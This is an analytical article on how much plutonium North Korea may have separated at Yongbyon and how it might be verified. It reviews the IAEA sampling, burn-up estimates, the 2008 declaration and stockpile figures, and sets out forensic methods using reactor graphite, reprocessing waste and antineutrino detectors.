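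The Agreed Framework collapsed at the end of 2002. According to the Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program*, North Korea removed the seals from the pond and expelled the last two inspectors that December. News outlets soon reported that American satellites had detected trucks moving fuel rods, and Wolfsthal's *Getting Back to Go* examined what North Korea might be doing with them. In January 2004, The Vindicator reported a former American official's statement that about 8,000 rods were missing. North Korea had reprocessed the fuel in 2003, which ended any chance of testing its proposed method for determining where the rods had been in the reactor.

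## What other evidence says about the missing plutonium

By the time North Korea reprocessed the 1994 fuel in 2003, outside analysts had spent ten years estimating the missing plutonium without evidence from that fuel. They used the IAEA's samples from the Radiochemical Laboratory, American intelligence on the 1989 shutdown, and the physical relationship between the heat a reactor generates and the plutonium it produces. The samples are good evidence that North Korea separated plutonium it never declared, but they do not show how much. Every estimate in kilograms depends on assumptions about how the reactor ran and how much fuel North Korea removed in 1989.

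### What the samples established

Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handled newly purified plutonium, and laboratories measured the americium-241 on the wipes. Purification removes americium, but plutonium-241 then decays into it with a half-life of 13.2 years, so the proportion of the two shows how long ago the separation took place. For *x* grams of americium-241 and *y* grams of plutonium-241, Albright gives the time since separation as

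$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{x+y}{y}\right)$$

with λ equal to 0.053 a year. In plutonium separated in spring 1990, about 11 per cent of the plutonium-241 would have become americium by the summer of 1992. For spring 1989 the figure is 16 per cent, and for spring 1991 it is 6. The IAEA's results fitted separations in all three years, whereas North Korea had declared a single campaign in 1990. The isotope ratios did not fit the declaration either. Plutonium in several waste samples and glove boxes contained a different share of plutonium-240 from the plutonium that North Korea presented as its product, so some of it must have come from other fuel. The fuel had also been irradiated more heavily than North Korea claimed.

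North Korea replied that the newer waste had become mixed with waste from a small separation in 1975, which used fuel from its research reactor. Some American and IAEA officials accepted that such explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for those in the glove boxes. A better technical objection is that the operators had cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which could in theory have removed plutonium and americium in different proportions and so shifted the apparent dates. The IAEA therefore also sampled nearby areas where nobody had used solvents, and found the same type of inconsistency.

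All these results are ratios, so they don't show the amount of plutonium. A wipe picks up a few particles, and their composition is the same whether ten grams or ten kilograms passed through the glove box. The three campaigns could therefore have been small trials. To find the amount, the inspectors needed to know how much waste the plant had produced in total, because dissolving a tonne of fuel leaves a predictable quantity of fission products.

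The special inspection was meant to examine two suspected nuclear waste sites. American satellite pictures gave some reason to think that one of them, a building about 150 metres from the Radiochemical Laboratory, held waste from that plant. Early pictures showed two trenches running between the building and the plant, as if for pipes. They also showed that the building had two storeys. North Korea later hid the lower one by banking earth around it. The other site resembled the waste stores that usually accompany Soviet-supplied research reactors, and North Korea had covered it with earth and landscaping. Waste there would probably have accounted for grams of plutonium, or a kilogram or two at most, so the building beside the plant mattered more for determining what had happened to the reactor's first core. According to an American official, North Korea camouflaged both sites shortly before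 inspections began. The pictures suggest concealment, but they could not show whether there was waste inside, or how much.

### From burn-up to kilograms

By the production rule, the reactor could have made at most about 6.6 kilograms of plutonium a year running at 80 per cent of full output, or 53 kilograms over the eight years from 1986 to 1994. Albright notes that the operators could not have reached this total without unloading the reactor at least once before 1994. For the three years or so before the 1989 shutdown, the limit is about 21 kilograms.

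Hardly anyone believes the reactor ran that well. An American official said it performed poorly for its first year and a half and only gradually approached its intended power. Another admitted that the intelligence agencies did not know its exact output in those years. Albright therefore used the IAEA's samples to estimate the plutonium in the 1989 fuel.

The sampled plutonium was slightly more than 97.5 per cent plutonium-239 and about 2.25 to 2.5 per cent plutonium-240. American government studies of similar reactors associate that mixture with a burn-up of about 300 to 330 MWd/t, at which a tonne of fuel contains 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium. He took the midpoint and multiplied it by the amount of fuel that the operators could have removed:

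$$25\ \text{t} \times 0.285\ \tfrac{\text{kg}}{\text{t}} \approx 7\ \text{kg} \qquad\qquad 50\ \text{t} \times 0.285\ \tfrac{\text{kg}}{\text{t}} \approx 14\ \text{kg}$$

If the operators recovered 90 per cent of this plutonium, they would have had 6 to 13 kilograms, or roughly 70 to 140 times the declared 90 grams. North Korea said the 90 grams came from damaged rods containing about 130 grams of plutonium, and that the other 40 grams had gone into waste and equipment.

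| Assumption | Value behind the range of 7 to 14 kg | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel removed in 1989 | 25 to 50 tonnes | If only the damaged rods came out, they held about 0.13 kg |
| Burn-up of that fuel | 300 to 330 MWd/t | At the 178 MWd/t that Christensen and colleagues calculate, a full core held 8.8 kg, not 14 |
| Plutonium formed per megawatt-day | 0.9 grams | The factor can vary by up to 10 per cent, or 1.4 kg for a full core |
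| Share recovered in reprocessing | 90 per cent | At the 70 per cent North Korea declared for 1990, a full core yielded about 10 kg, not 13 |

The weakest assumption is the one about burn-up, which is that the undeclared fuel resembled the fuel the samples came from and that the samples represent an average. The first part may be wrong, since the samples could have come largely from the damaged rods. If 86 rods held 130 grams, their burn-up was around 250 MWd/t, well above the core average that Christensen and colleagues calculate. That would make sense if the rods had failed in the hotter central channels.

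The second is doubtful for a full core. To average 315 MWd/t, the reactor would have had to run at the equivalent of full power 55 per cent of the time from its start-up, which is hard to reconcile with its reported troubles. For the case in which half the core was removed, the American official gave an average of only 200 MWd/t across the whole core. Albright reconciled this with the samples by pointing out that operators who unload part of a core normally take the most irradiated fuel first.

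A simple calculation supports him. In an idealised cylindrical core, the inner half of the channels has nearly 1.6 times the core's average burn-up. If the whole core averaged 200 MWd/t, the inner half would have averaged about 315, which is what the samples indicated. The estimate of 7 kilograms for half a core therefore fits both the samples and the reports of poor performance.

The estimate of 14 kilograms for a full core fits them less well. When operators dissolve a whole core together, the central rods contribute more plutonium than the others, and their plutonium has a higher proportion of plutonium-240. The mixture therefore looks as if it came from fuel more heavily irradiated than the core's average. In simple models of the neutron flux, the apparent irradiation is 1.3 to 1.8 times the true average, depending on how quickly the flux falls off towards the edge. Plutonium that seemed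 to come from fuel irradiated to 315 MWd/t could then have come from a whole core that averaged 175 to 240 MWd/t and contained about 9 to 12 kilograms of plutonium. This correction would be unnecessary if the government studies had already allowed for mixing.

The number of refuelling machines also matters less than it seems, because the plutonium was concentrated in the centre of the core. One machine might have had time to replace only half the core during a 70-day shutdown, but the inner half held 70 to 80 per cent of the plutonium. A second machine would have doubled the fuel removed and added perhaps 2 to 5 kilograms of plutonium.

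### What American intelligence concluded

When Aspin disclosed the 1989 shutdown on television, he said North Korea might have enough plutonium for one bomb, or "maybe a bomb and a half at the outside". U.S. government estimates varied. The State Department estimated the 1989 plutonium at about 6 to 8 kilograms, according to *Summary of North Korea's Nuclear Arsenal* by POGO, an American watchdog group. The CIA estimated 8 to 9 kilograms, according to *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2006* (Albright and Brannan, 2006).

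Albright and Brannan describe the intelligence community's overall figure, up to 10 kilograms of plutonium separated before 1992, as a "worst-case" estimate. It included plutonium from the Soviet-supplied research reactor as well as the 5 MWe reactor. Some agencies thought the research reactor had produced 1 to 2 kilograms, while others estimated no more than a few hundred grams. The IAEA independently reached the smaller figure.

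CIA officials involved in the assessments said in interviews that there was a better than even chance that North Korea had separated the 8 to 9 kilograms. Albright and Brannan write that the basis for this judgment is open to debate. The shutdown gave North Korea an opportunity, and the samples showed that it had reprocessed something undeclared. Reaching 8 or 9 kilograms also requires assuming that North Korea used most of that opportunity. That may well be a fair guess about a government that had built a large reprocessing plant, but the probability describes the analysts' confidence and does not come from a measurement.

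The number of bombs is even less certain than the amount of plutonium. Albright and Brannan assume 4 to 5 kilograms of plutonium for each weapon and losses of 20 per cent, the figure Energy Department intelligence analysts used for a first effort. Those losses would reduce 8 or 9 kilograms to about 6.5 to 7, enough for one weapon. North Korea could have made two only if it had started with 9 kilograms, used 4 in each weapon, and recycled all the scrap from making the first.

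Public statements ranged much more widely. Charles Kartman, who headed the organisation set up to build North Korea's replacement reactors under the Agreed Framework, thought the plutonium separated before 1994 was enough for one weapon at most, and possibly none. *North Korea … after further review* (Lewis, 2004) contrasts this with Donald Rumsfeld's assertion, as defence secretary, that North Korea had enough for "two to three, maybe even four to five" warheads. At 4 kilograms each, four warheads would take 16 kilograms, more than the highest estimate for the whole 1989 core even before losses.

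Estimates from outside government fell over time, though no new evidence about 1989 prompted the changes. In 1994 Albright called 7 to 14 kilograms the most credible upper bound. By 2006, he and Brannan estimated that 1 to 10 kilograms had been discharged before 1990, including any from the research reactor, and that 0 to 10 kilograms had been separated. The upper figure fell because they assumed less irradiation or less fuel. The zero allows for the possibility that North Korea's declaration was close to the truth. Later modellers took the declared history as their starting point. *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) assumes in its main scenario that no fuel was reprocessed before 1994, and treats a secret first core as an alternative.

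### How much the 1994 core contained

The plutonium in the fuel unloaded in 1994 was never disputed in the same way, but its amount is also an estimate. Albright put it at 25 kilograms, give or take 8, based on his lower and upper limits for the burn-up. The fuel would have contained about 17 kilograms at 400 MWd/t and 33 at 800.

Later estimates are slightly higher and appear more precise. Albright and Brannan estimate 27 to 29 kilograms, and simulations by de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt give 27.6 ± 1.8 kilograms. The narrower ranges reflect the burn-up each calculation assumes. Nobody measured the plutonium in the rods while they were in the pond, so the older, wider range is still safer to use.

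The 2003 reprocessing could have settled the question, because a plant's operator knows fairly accurately how much plutonium the plant separates. Only North Korea had those results, and it first offered a version of them in late 2007.

### The declaration of 30 kilograms

In 2007 North Korea agreed, in talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, to disable its plants at Yongbyon and declare its nuclear programmes. It said it had notified the United States of its declaration that November, and press reports in December put its plutonium at about 30 kilograms. North Korea submitted a formal declaration in June 2008. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had visited North Korea several times. Foreign Ministry officials told him during one visit that they had reported an inventory of 30 kilograms of separated plutonium, according to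 his account published by the Nautilus Institute (2008).

*Technical Assessment of DPRK nuclear program and prospects* (Hecker, 2008) gives the most detailed breakdown of North Korea's plutonium declaration. North Korea declared a total of 37.7 kilograms, of which 7.7 were in the fuel then being unloaded from the reactor and 30 had come from reprocessing in 2003 and 2005. Of the reprocessed plutonium, 26 kilograms were in weapons or weapon parts, about 2 had been used in the 2006 nuclear test, and 2 remained in the reprocessing plant's equipment and waste. North Korea claimed only 62 grams for the years before 1994, less than the 90 grams it had declared in 1992.

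Other reports give slightly different figures. Daily NK's *26kg of plutonium used for product* cites a Japanese newspaper's figures of 38.5 kilograms produced and 31 extracted, and Global Security Newswire (2008) gives 30.8 extracted. The figures of 30 and 37 kilograms in later literature are compatible because the larger includes plutonium still inside used fuel.

The declaration is weak evidence against a large removal in 1989. It attributes practically all the separated plutonium to the two later campaigns and leaves none for a secret first core. But this repeats what North Korea said in 1992, and a government that had hidden a core then would have left it out of the new declaration too. No outsider weighed the plutonium, so the figure can be tested only by comparing it with what the known fuel should have contained.

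By that comparison, the 30 kilograms of plutonium that North Korea said it had reprocessed is low. Albright and Brannan put the 1994 core at 27 to 29 kilograms and thought the fuel unloaded in 2005 held another 10 to 15. Those two cores alone should have contained at least 37 kilograms, 7 more than North Korea declared, not counting any from 1989. American officials told reporters that they had expected a figure closer to 50. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a specialist blog, called 30 kilograms "almost (but not quite) implausibly little". In *North Korea's Plutonium Declaration*, an analysis of the first reports, Albright, Brannan and Shire (2008) placed the figure near the bottom of their own range of 28 to 50 kilograms, which allowed for a possible early core. They warned that such a low figure was bound to increase suspicion that North Korea was holding some plutonium back.

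North Korea's declaration might also have been honest. It declared 7.7 kilograms in the fuel irradiated from 2005 to 2007, for which de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt calculate about 12. Albright's outside estimate, given to Global Security Newswire, was 6 or 7 kilograms, which roughly agrees with North Korea's figure. The reactor had evidently run less well than the simulation assumes. If it had run equally badly from 2003 to 2005, the fuel from those years would have contained about 8 kilograms, leaving 22 for the 1994 core. This is well within the original estimate of 25 plus or minus 8, and corresponds to a burn-up of roughly 525 MWd/t.

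Even if North Korea's burnup figure of 525 MWd/t is accurate, it does not rule out a secret replacement of the core in 1989. Fuel loaded that year could have reached 525 MWd/t with the reactor running at just under 60 per cent of full power, whereas 800 MWd/t would have required an implausible 85 per cent. The lower figure would therefore make a secret second core easier to achieve than many of the earlier estimates implied. An inaccurate figure would not support North Korea's account either.

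North Korea also declared that it used 2 kilograms of plutonium in its first nuclear test, but Hecker estimated about 6, the amount in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. If he was right and the rest of the declaration was correct, North Korea had about 4 kilograms more than it declared. The extra plutonium could have come from fuel removed in 1989, or from the reactor producing more than declared in any later year. Hecker's estimate could also be too high, since a country that had obtained weapon designs from abroad might have needed less.

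Hecker had estimated North Korea's separated plutonium at 40 to 50 kilograms after the 2006 test and again in December 2008, but he wrote that the 26 kilograms in weapons "is low, but may be correct", and that inspectors would have to verify it. His list of checks included the records of all the production plants, samples of the reactor's graphite, the plutonium stuck in the reprocessing equipment, and the waste. North Korea had by then handed over more than 18,000 pages of production records, but it resisted sampling, which Hecker connected with publicity about traces of highly enriched uranium. The talks broke down without agreement on how to verify the declaration, and inspectors still had no access to the reprocessing waste that the IAEA had asked to see in 1993.

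### The old gap in the present stock

North Korea has since reprocessed several more loads of fuel and tested five more bombs. Estimates of its plutonium in 2025 and 2026 seem to disagree by more than a factor of two, largely because they count different things.

The lowest estimates come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in SIPRI's yearbook, lists 0.04 tonnes (40 kilograms) of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, and IPFM's *North Korea* gives about 40 kilograms. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) states that the yearbook publishes the panel's own estimates, so the two figures do not independently confirm each other.

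Albright's median estimate is 73 kilograms at the end of 2025, but he told VOA (2026) that this was plutonium produced, before subtracting what North Korea had used in tests or lost in processing. CSIS, a Washington think tank, quotes South Korea's unification minister as saying in March 2026 that North Korea might have extracted around 100 kilograms over 30 years, including 16 in the previous year. *Arsenal and Missile Types*, from the American nuclear security non-profit NTI, gives a stockpile of 66 to 81 kilograms.

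| Estimate | Date | Plutonium | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, no early core | 2020 | 40.4 ± 8.0 kg | Metal left after losses and tests |
| de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, full core removed in 1989 | 2020 | 45.7 ± 9.5 kg | Metal left after losses and tests |
| Kristensen and Korda | Start of 2025 | About 40 kg | Separated plutonium left after tests |
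| Albright, in VOA | End of 2025 | 73 kg | Separated plutonium before losses and tests |
| South Korean minister, in CSIS | March 2026 | About 100 kg | All plutonium extracted over 30 years |

Albright's figure of 73 kilograms is close to the lower ones once processing losses and nuclear tests are deducted. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt assume that North Korea lost 10 per cent of its plutonium in reprocessing and another 10 per cent in making metal, and that it used a total of 22 kilograms in four of its six tests. The same deductions would reduce Albright's figure to about 37 kilograms, or to 44 if it already allows for reprocessing losses. The minister's figure of 16 kilograms is harder to reconcile. The 5 MWe reactor would take more than two and a half years to produce that much at about 6 kilograms a year, so the plutonium would have to include fuel that had accumulated over several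 years or come from another reactor.

The two simulated histories in the table differ by only 5.3 kilograms, although the secret core would have contained about 9. Losses account for part of this shortfall. The rest probably arises because, in the model, the fuel used from 1989 to 1994 contains slightly less plutonium than fuel that had been in the reactor since 1986. Either figure is smaller than the uncertainty on each estimate and about as large as the rounding in SIPRI's table, where 0.04 tonnes could mean 35 to 45 kilograms.

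The missing plutonium now matters little to North Korea's military strength. In 1994 it could have meant that the country had one or perhaps two bombs rather than none. IPFM now estimates an arsenal of about 50 warheads, with enough material for as many as 90, and most of that material is uranium. Open Nuclear Network's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* reports an assessment by VERTIC, a British research group, that North Korea could have produced up to 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes of highly enriched uranium by the end of 2025. Plutonium is still scarcer, and *Fissile Material and Nuclear Force Structure in North Korea*, from the British defence institute RUSI, judges that its supply probably still constrains the country. A few extra kilograms would therefore matter more than their share of the total suggests. But the reactor can make 8 or 9 kilograms in about a year and a half, and ISIS's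 *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) reports the IAEA's assessment that North Korea was reprocessing fuel again that year.

The gap would matter much more in a disarmament agreement. If North Korea offered to give up all its plutonium, inspectors would have to judge whether it had kept enough for a weapon or two, which would leave it a nuclear power. The amount in dispute at Yongbyon is about 8 kilograms. An error of that size would be negligible in a large arsenal. Kristensen and Korda attach an uncertainty of 8 tonnes to Russia's military plutonium, about a thousand times as much.

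The inspectors would also find many places in the accounts where 8 kilograms could go unnoticed. The simulation by de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt assumes losses totaling 14.6 kilograms, and an error of 2 kilograms in each of the four plutonium tests would add another 8. North Korea could attribute missing plutonium to waste, scrap or a larger bomb, and the inspectors would need to measure the waste and check the test records to contradict it. They would also need an estimate of the reactor's total plutonium production that did not rely on North Korea's statements, which sampling the reactor's graphite could provide.

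## Reconstructing the history from graphite or antineutrinos

The fuel left the reactor in 1994, but the roughly 300 tonnes of graphite that had surrounded it stayed in place. Operators of such reactors replace the fuel many times but normally keep the same graphite, so the graphite at Yongbyon absorbed neutrons from every load of fuel, whether or not North Korea declared it. If the operators secretly removed a core in 1989, by 1994 the graphite had absorbed more neutrons than the fuel in the reactor could account for. Checking this does not require knowing where any particular rod had been.

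A running reactor also gives off antineutrinos, particles that pass through shielding and buildings almost unhindered. They carry information about the reactor's power and fuel, but only a detector running at the time can record them.

### How graphite keeps a record

In *Nuclear Archaeology*, Fetter (1993) proposed estimating a reactor's past plutonium production from the permanent parts of its core. Writing a year before the discharge, he gave North Korea as a current example of the problem. He warned that a state that wanted to hide some plutonium "could invent a false operating history" in which the reactor reached its present condition without refuelling.

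Fetter wanted to measure long-lived radioactive atoms such as calcium-41, which forms when ordinary calcium in the graphite absorbs a neutron. He expected an accuracy of about 10 per cent. He ruled out carbon-14, which forms from the carbon in graphite, because it also forms from nitrogen. Eight parts per million of nitrogen would produce as much carbon-14 as the graphite does, and the nitrogen content changes over a reactor's life.

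Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States turned the idea into the graphite isotope ratio method, which compares two isotopes of the same impurity. The amount of an impurity varies widely between batches of graphite, and Fetter lists calcium at 0.13 to 210 parts per million. But the starting ratio between an element's isotopes is nearly the same everywhere, so an inspector doesn't need a sample of the original graphite.

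Natural boron is 19.9 per cent boron-10 and 80.1 per cent boron-11. Boron-10 absorbs slow neutrons very readily and breaks up into lithium and helium, while boron-11 hardly absorbs them. The boron-10 therefore gradually disappears:

$$R = R_0 \, e^{\sigma\Phi} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Phi = \frac{1}{\sigma}\ln\frac{R}{R_0}$$

*R* is the ratio of boron-11 to boron-10, and *R*<sub>0</sub> is its natural value of about 4. Φ is the fluence at that point in the graphite, and σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs neutrons. Titanium-48 absorbs neutrons much more slowly, becoming titanium-49. Gesh (2004), in *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer*, recommends titanium for reactors with high lifetime exposure and boron for those with low exposure, such as the one at Yongbyon.

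The same neutrons that destroy boron-10 in the graphite turn uranium into plutonium in the fuel beside it, so a reactor model can convert one into the other. For the 5 MWe reactor, a formula that de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt fitted to their simulations comes to roughly

$$m_{\mathrm{Pu}} \approx 32 \,\ln\frac{R}{4}$$

with the plutonium in kilograms. Each doubling of the ratio thus corresponds to another 22 kilograms. Averaged over the core, the ratio in April 1994 would have been about 9.6 if the original fuel had stayed in throughout, and about 12 if a whole core had left in 1989. Mass spectrometers can measure such ratios to 1 per cent or better, so they could easily tell these two values apart.

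### From samples to a total

Inspectors insert a cutting machine into an empty fuel channel and remove plugs of graphite about 1 centimetre across and 2 centimetres long. The laboratory has to clean the plugs because boron is common in the environment and leaking fuel may have left uranium and plutonium on the channel wall. A computer model of a single channel then converts each measured isotope ratio into the amount of plutonium made in the fuel next to the sample. Analysts fit a smooth three-dimensional surface through these local values and add up the plutonium under it to estimate the total. A few hundred samples can represent the whole core because neutrons travel a long way between collisions in graphite, so exposure changes gradually across the core.

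*Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration* (Kang, 2011) simulated this procedure for the 5 MWe reactor, with 200 sampling points in one quarter of the core. Kang's figures for the lower half of one heavily irradiated channel show how strong the signal is. The last column follows from the boron formula.

| Height in the graphite | Boron-10 atoms per 1,000 of boron-11 | Neutron exposure, as a share of the peak |
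|---|---|---|
| Before irradiation | 248 | 0% |
| 0–60 cm | 50.7 | 37% |
| 60–120 cm | 19.2 | 59% |
| 120–180 cm | 8.3 | 78% |
| 180–240 cm | 4.5 | 93% |
| 240–300 cm | 3.3 | 100% |

Kang used the 200 simulated samples to reconstruct a total of 42.84 kilograms of plutonium. The detailed core model that had generated the samples gave 42.39 kilograms, a difference of 1.1 per cent. The exercise shows that the mapping step works, but it leaves out most practical sources of error. The samples had no measurement errors, and the model assumed that the control rods were always fully withdrawn.

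### The test at Trawsfynydd

Between 1995 and 1997 the Pacific Northwest researchers tried the method on a full-sized reactor, the second unit of the Trawsfynydd power station in Wales, which was about to be dismantled. They took 90 samples and measured mainly titanium. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate* stresses that the researchers made the estimate without knowing the operator's declared figure.

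They estimated 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, with a standard error of 5.2 per cent. Wood, Reid and colleagues (2002), in *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium*, report that this was within 0.3 per cent of the operator's records. Some of that agreement was luck, because an estimate with that standard error would land so close only about one time in twenty. The standard error is therefore a better guide than the 0.3 per cent difference to how accurate the method would be on another reactor. Christensen and colleagues put the method's accuracy at 1 to 5 per cent.

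Trawsfynydd was also an easier case than Yongbyon in some ways. The operator cooperated fully and supplied the fuel-management history, operating conditions and design data, withholding only the plutonium figures. The reactor had also made about 130 times as much plutonium as the North Korean one had by 1994, which is why titanium worked. The boron version needed a separate test, which was done in 2000 on BEPO, an old British experimental reactor. Gesh reports that boron and uranium ratios from a BEPO sample both gave about 0.16 grams of plutonium per centimetre of fuel, and that the neutron exposure they implied agreed well with the published value.

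The error depends on how much inspectors know about the reactor. In the 2002 article, Wood and colleagues put it at 7 per cent for about 30 well-placed samples when inspectors know very little, not even the graphite's temperature to within 400 degrees. It fell to about 2.6 per cent when they assumed more realistic knowledge of the Russian reactors they were considering. *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) claims under 2 per cent for well-characterised graphite reactors, but notes that no government had yet formally used the method to verify anything. For a first visit to Yongbyon with an unhelpful operator, 5 to 7 per cent is the safer assumption.

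### What it could have settled before 2003

The fuel discharged in 1994 contained 27.7 kilograms of plutonium under either of the histories that Christensen and colleagues modelled. Graphite measurements would have given a total of 27.7 kilograms if that fuel was the first core, and 36.5 if there had been an earlier core. Inspectors could therefore have measured the plutonium in the pond fuel, regardless of how the fuel was arranged, and subtracted it from the graphite total. If each measurement had a standard error of 5 per cent, the difference with an earlier core would have been 8.8 kilograms, with a standard error of 2.3. Because that difference is nearly four standard errors from zero, inspectors could have determined without the burn-up map whether the discharged fuel was the first core.

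A partial replacement would have been harder to establish. Half a core at the same burn-up contained about 4.4 kilograms of plutonium, only twice the combined error, so inspectors would have needed accuracy closer to 2 per cent. They could never have detected the few dozen grams separating an honest declaration from a slightly dishonest one.

Converting neutron exposure into plutonium is complicated because some plutonium fissions while it is still in the reactor. Two loads of fuel irradiated briefly therefore yield more plutonium than one load irradiated for longer that has released the same total heat. In the simulations by Christensen and colleagues, fuel at 178 MWd/t holds about 16 per cent more plutonium per unit of heat than fuel at 648 MWd/t. To calculate the mass of plutonium exactly, inspectors would need to know how often the operators had refuelled, which was the point in dispute.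 They could avoid most of this problem by comparing the neutron exposure of the graphite and the fuel directly. If the operators had replaced the whole core, the graphite would show exposure equivalent to 826 MWd/t, against 648 MWd/t in the fuel.

The method was not ready during the crisis. According to the 2014 review by Wood and colleagues, researchers first showed that it worked in principle in 1994, on archived graphite from an American and a French reactor. By 2000, they had demonstrated the low-exposure version on BEPO. The 5 MWe reactor was still shut down under the Agreed Framework, its graphite had been exposed to neutrons only from 1986 to 1994, and the old fuel was in cans a short distance away. For about three years, everything needed for the comparison existed except North Korea's permission. The Agreed Framework did not require North Korea to comply fully with safeguards until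 key components for the promised replacement reactors were due for delivery, and that stage never came.

### How later operation blurred the record

North Korea restarted the reactor in early 2003 and reprocessed the 1994 fuel that year, so inspectors lost the fuel total, and new neutrons began to add to the old ones in the graphite. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt estimate the plutonium from each run:

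| Period of operation | Plutonium produced |
|---|---|
| 1986–1994, one core | 27.6 ± 1.8 kg |
| 2003–2005 | 12.8 ± 2.2 kg |
| 2005–2007 | 12.1 ± 2.0 kg |
| 2013–2015 | 12.1 ± 2.0 kg |
| 2016–2018 | 12.8 ± 2.2 kg |

Measuring the graphite gives only the total plutonium produced over all the reactor's runs. To isolate the early years, an inspector has to subtract the four later runs, which together produced an estimated 49.8 kilograms. That estimate could be off by up to 8.4 kilograms if outsiders have misjudged the reactor's performance in the same direction each time, which is almost as much plutonium as in the secret core. Even a perfect measurement of the graphite would therefore no longer answer the question unless North Korea also supplied reliable records of the later runs. The problem has probably worsened since, as there were signs in 2021 that the reactor was running again.

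The boron in the middle of the core is also becoming less useful as an indicator. If Kang's channel kept losing boron-10 at the same rate up to 2018, it would have had only about 0.3 atoms of boron-10 left for every 1,000 of boron-11. At that level, if fresh contamination made up one part in a thousand of a sample's boron, the sample would show nearly twice the true proportion of boron-10, and the inferred exposure would be about 9 per cent too low. Other impurities could serve as a check. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt calculate that a 1 per cent measurement error would change the plutonium estimate by about 0.6 kilograms using boron, 1 kilogram using dysprosium and 5.6 kilograms using samarium. These figures exclude errors in the reactor model, and nobody outside North Korea knows which impurities the reactor's graphite contains.

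Graphite remains a good test of a declared lifetime plutonium total. If North Korea's 2008 figure of 37.7 kilograms was right except that it omitted a first core, the real total was about 46.5 kilograms, and a graphite measurement with a 5 per cent error would very probably have revealed the difference. It could not have shown that the extra 9 kilograms dated from 1989, because they might equally have come from under-reported operation in 2004. For a disarmament agreement, knowing when the plutonium was made matters less than knowing that it exists.

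The graphite record is permanent but cannot be used to date anything, because De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt accept only isotopes that are stable or extremely long-lived, whose ratios depend on neutron exposure and not on elapsed time. The graphite also does not show what happened to the fuel afterwards. The ratios are the same whether workers separated the plutonium and made it into a bomb core or left it in the spent rods. Fetter pointed out that the record is also ambiguous because an operator can use spare neutrons to make tritium, a hydrogen isotope used in some weapons, instead of plutonium. He regarded this mainly as a problem with heavy-water reactors.

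Better monitoring could at least keep future production from adding to the uncertainty. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt discuss small metal tags, containing chosen isotopes, that inspectors would leave in the fuel channels and collect every one to three years. In their simulation, a gadolinium tag measures a year's plutonium production of 5.8 kilograms to within about 40 grams, even with a 2 per cent measurement error. No one has yet designed such a tag in detail, and North Korea would have to admit inspectors to a working reactor.

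### Counting cores from their waste

Reprocessing waste might show how many cores there were, which the graphite does not. In a 2025 simulation, Jung and colleagues assumed that North Korea had put the waste from every core into one tank, and asked whether a sample from the tank could distinguish five cores from six. Five cores would mean that the fuel discharged in 1994 was the original load, while a sixth would mean that North Korea had removed a full core in 1989.

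The researchers generated artificial samples for both histories and fitted a five-core and a six-core model to each. They scored each model with a technique that in effect leaves out each of the eight isotope ratios in turn and predicts it from the other seven. The correct model scored higher in both cases. When they gave the analysis a range of burn-ups that was too high, the results clustered at the bottom of the range, so an inspector could tell in which direction the declaration was wrong.

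This result is promising for the first-core question because it does not depend on dating the waste. But the study tested an easy version of the problem. The researchers used the same reactor model to generate the samples and to interpret them, assumed a 5 per cent error in every ratio, and did not consider partial cores. When they started from the best current estimates of each core's burn-up, the waste added little to what they already knew about most of the individual cores. A real inspector would also have to be sure that the tank held all the waste, and North Korea has been hiding suspected waste sites since 1992. Jung and colleagues suggest using waste and graphite together, since a false declaration would then have to match two independent physical records to escape detection.

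### What antineutrino detectors might have seen

The fragments from each fission emit about six antineutrinos as they decay. Nearly all of these pass through any detector, but occasionally one strikes a proton and turns it into a neutron and a positron, the positively charged counterpart of an electron. The positron produces an immediate flash of light in a suitable liquid or plastic. A little later, a nucleus such as gadolinium or lithium captures the neutron and produces another flash. The characteristic delay between the flashes lets physicists distinguish antineutrinos from other radiation.

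The rate of these double flashes indicates the reactor's power. Their energies depend on the fuel, because plutonium and uranium fissions produce different spectra, so a detector can measure burn-up separately from power. If the operators replace the core, the burn-up drops while the running total of heat released keeps rising, and the two no longer match.

Christensen and colleagues calculated what such detectors could have contributed in North Korea. They assumed 5-tonne detectors that would each fit in a standard shipping container, placed only where the IAEA had access. At 20 metres from the 5 MWe reactor, a detector would register about 95,000 antineutrinos a year and measure the power to about 2 per cent.

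A detector installed there in 1992 would have been too late to reveal a secret core, because the two histories had converged by then. If it had been running since 1986, it could have detected the swap and measured the plutonium in the removed core to within about 2 kilograms. North Korea had no safeguards agreement covering the reactor in those years, so the physicists looked for indirect evidence.

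The Soviet-supplied research reactor, 1.2 kilometres from the 5 MWe reactor, had been under safeguards since 1977 and was shut down for about 100 days a year. During those shutdowns, a detector beside it could have picked up antineutrinos from the 5 MWe reactor. The declared history implies that the 5 MWe reactor ran at about 8 megawatts thermal between the 1989 shutdown and the first inspection. A fresh core loaded in 1989 would have needed about 18 megawatts to reach the same burnup by then. In a simulation, 200 days of detector data distinguished the two cases at 3.2 sigma, a difference that chance would produce roughly once in 700 tries.

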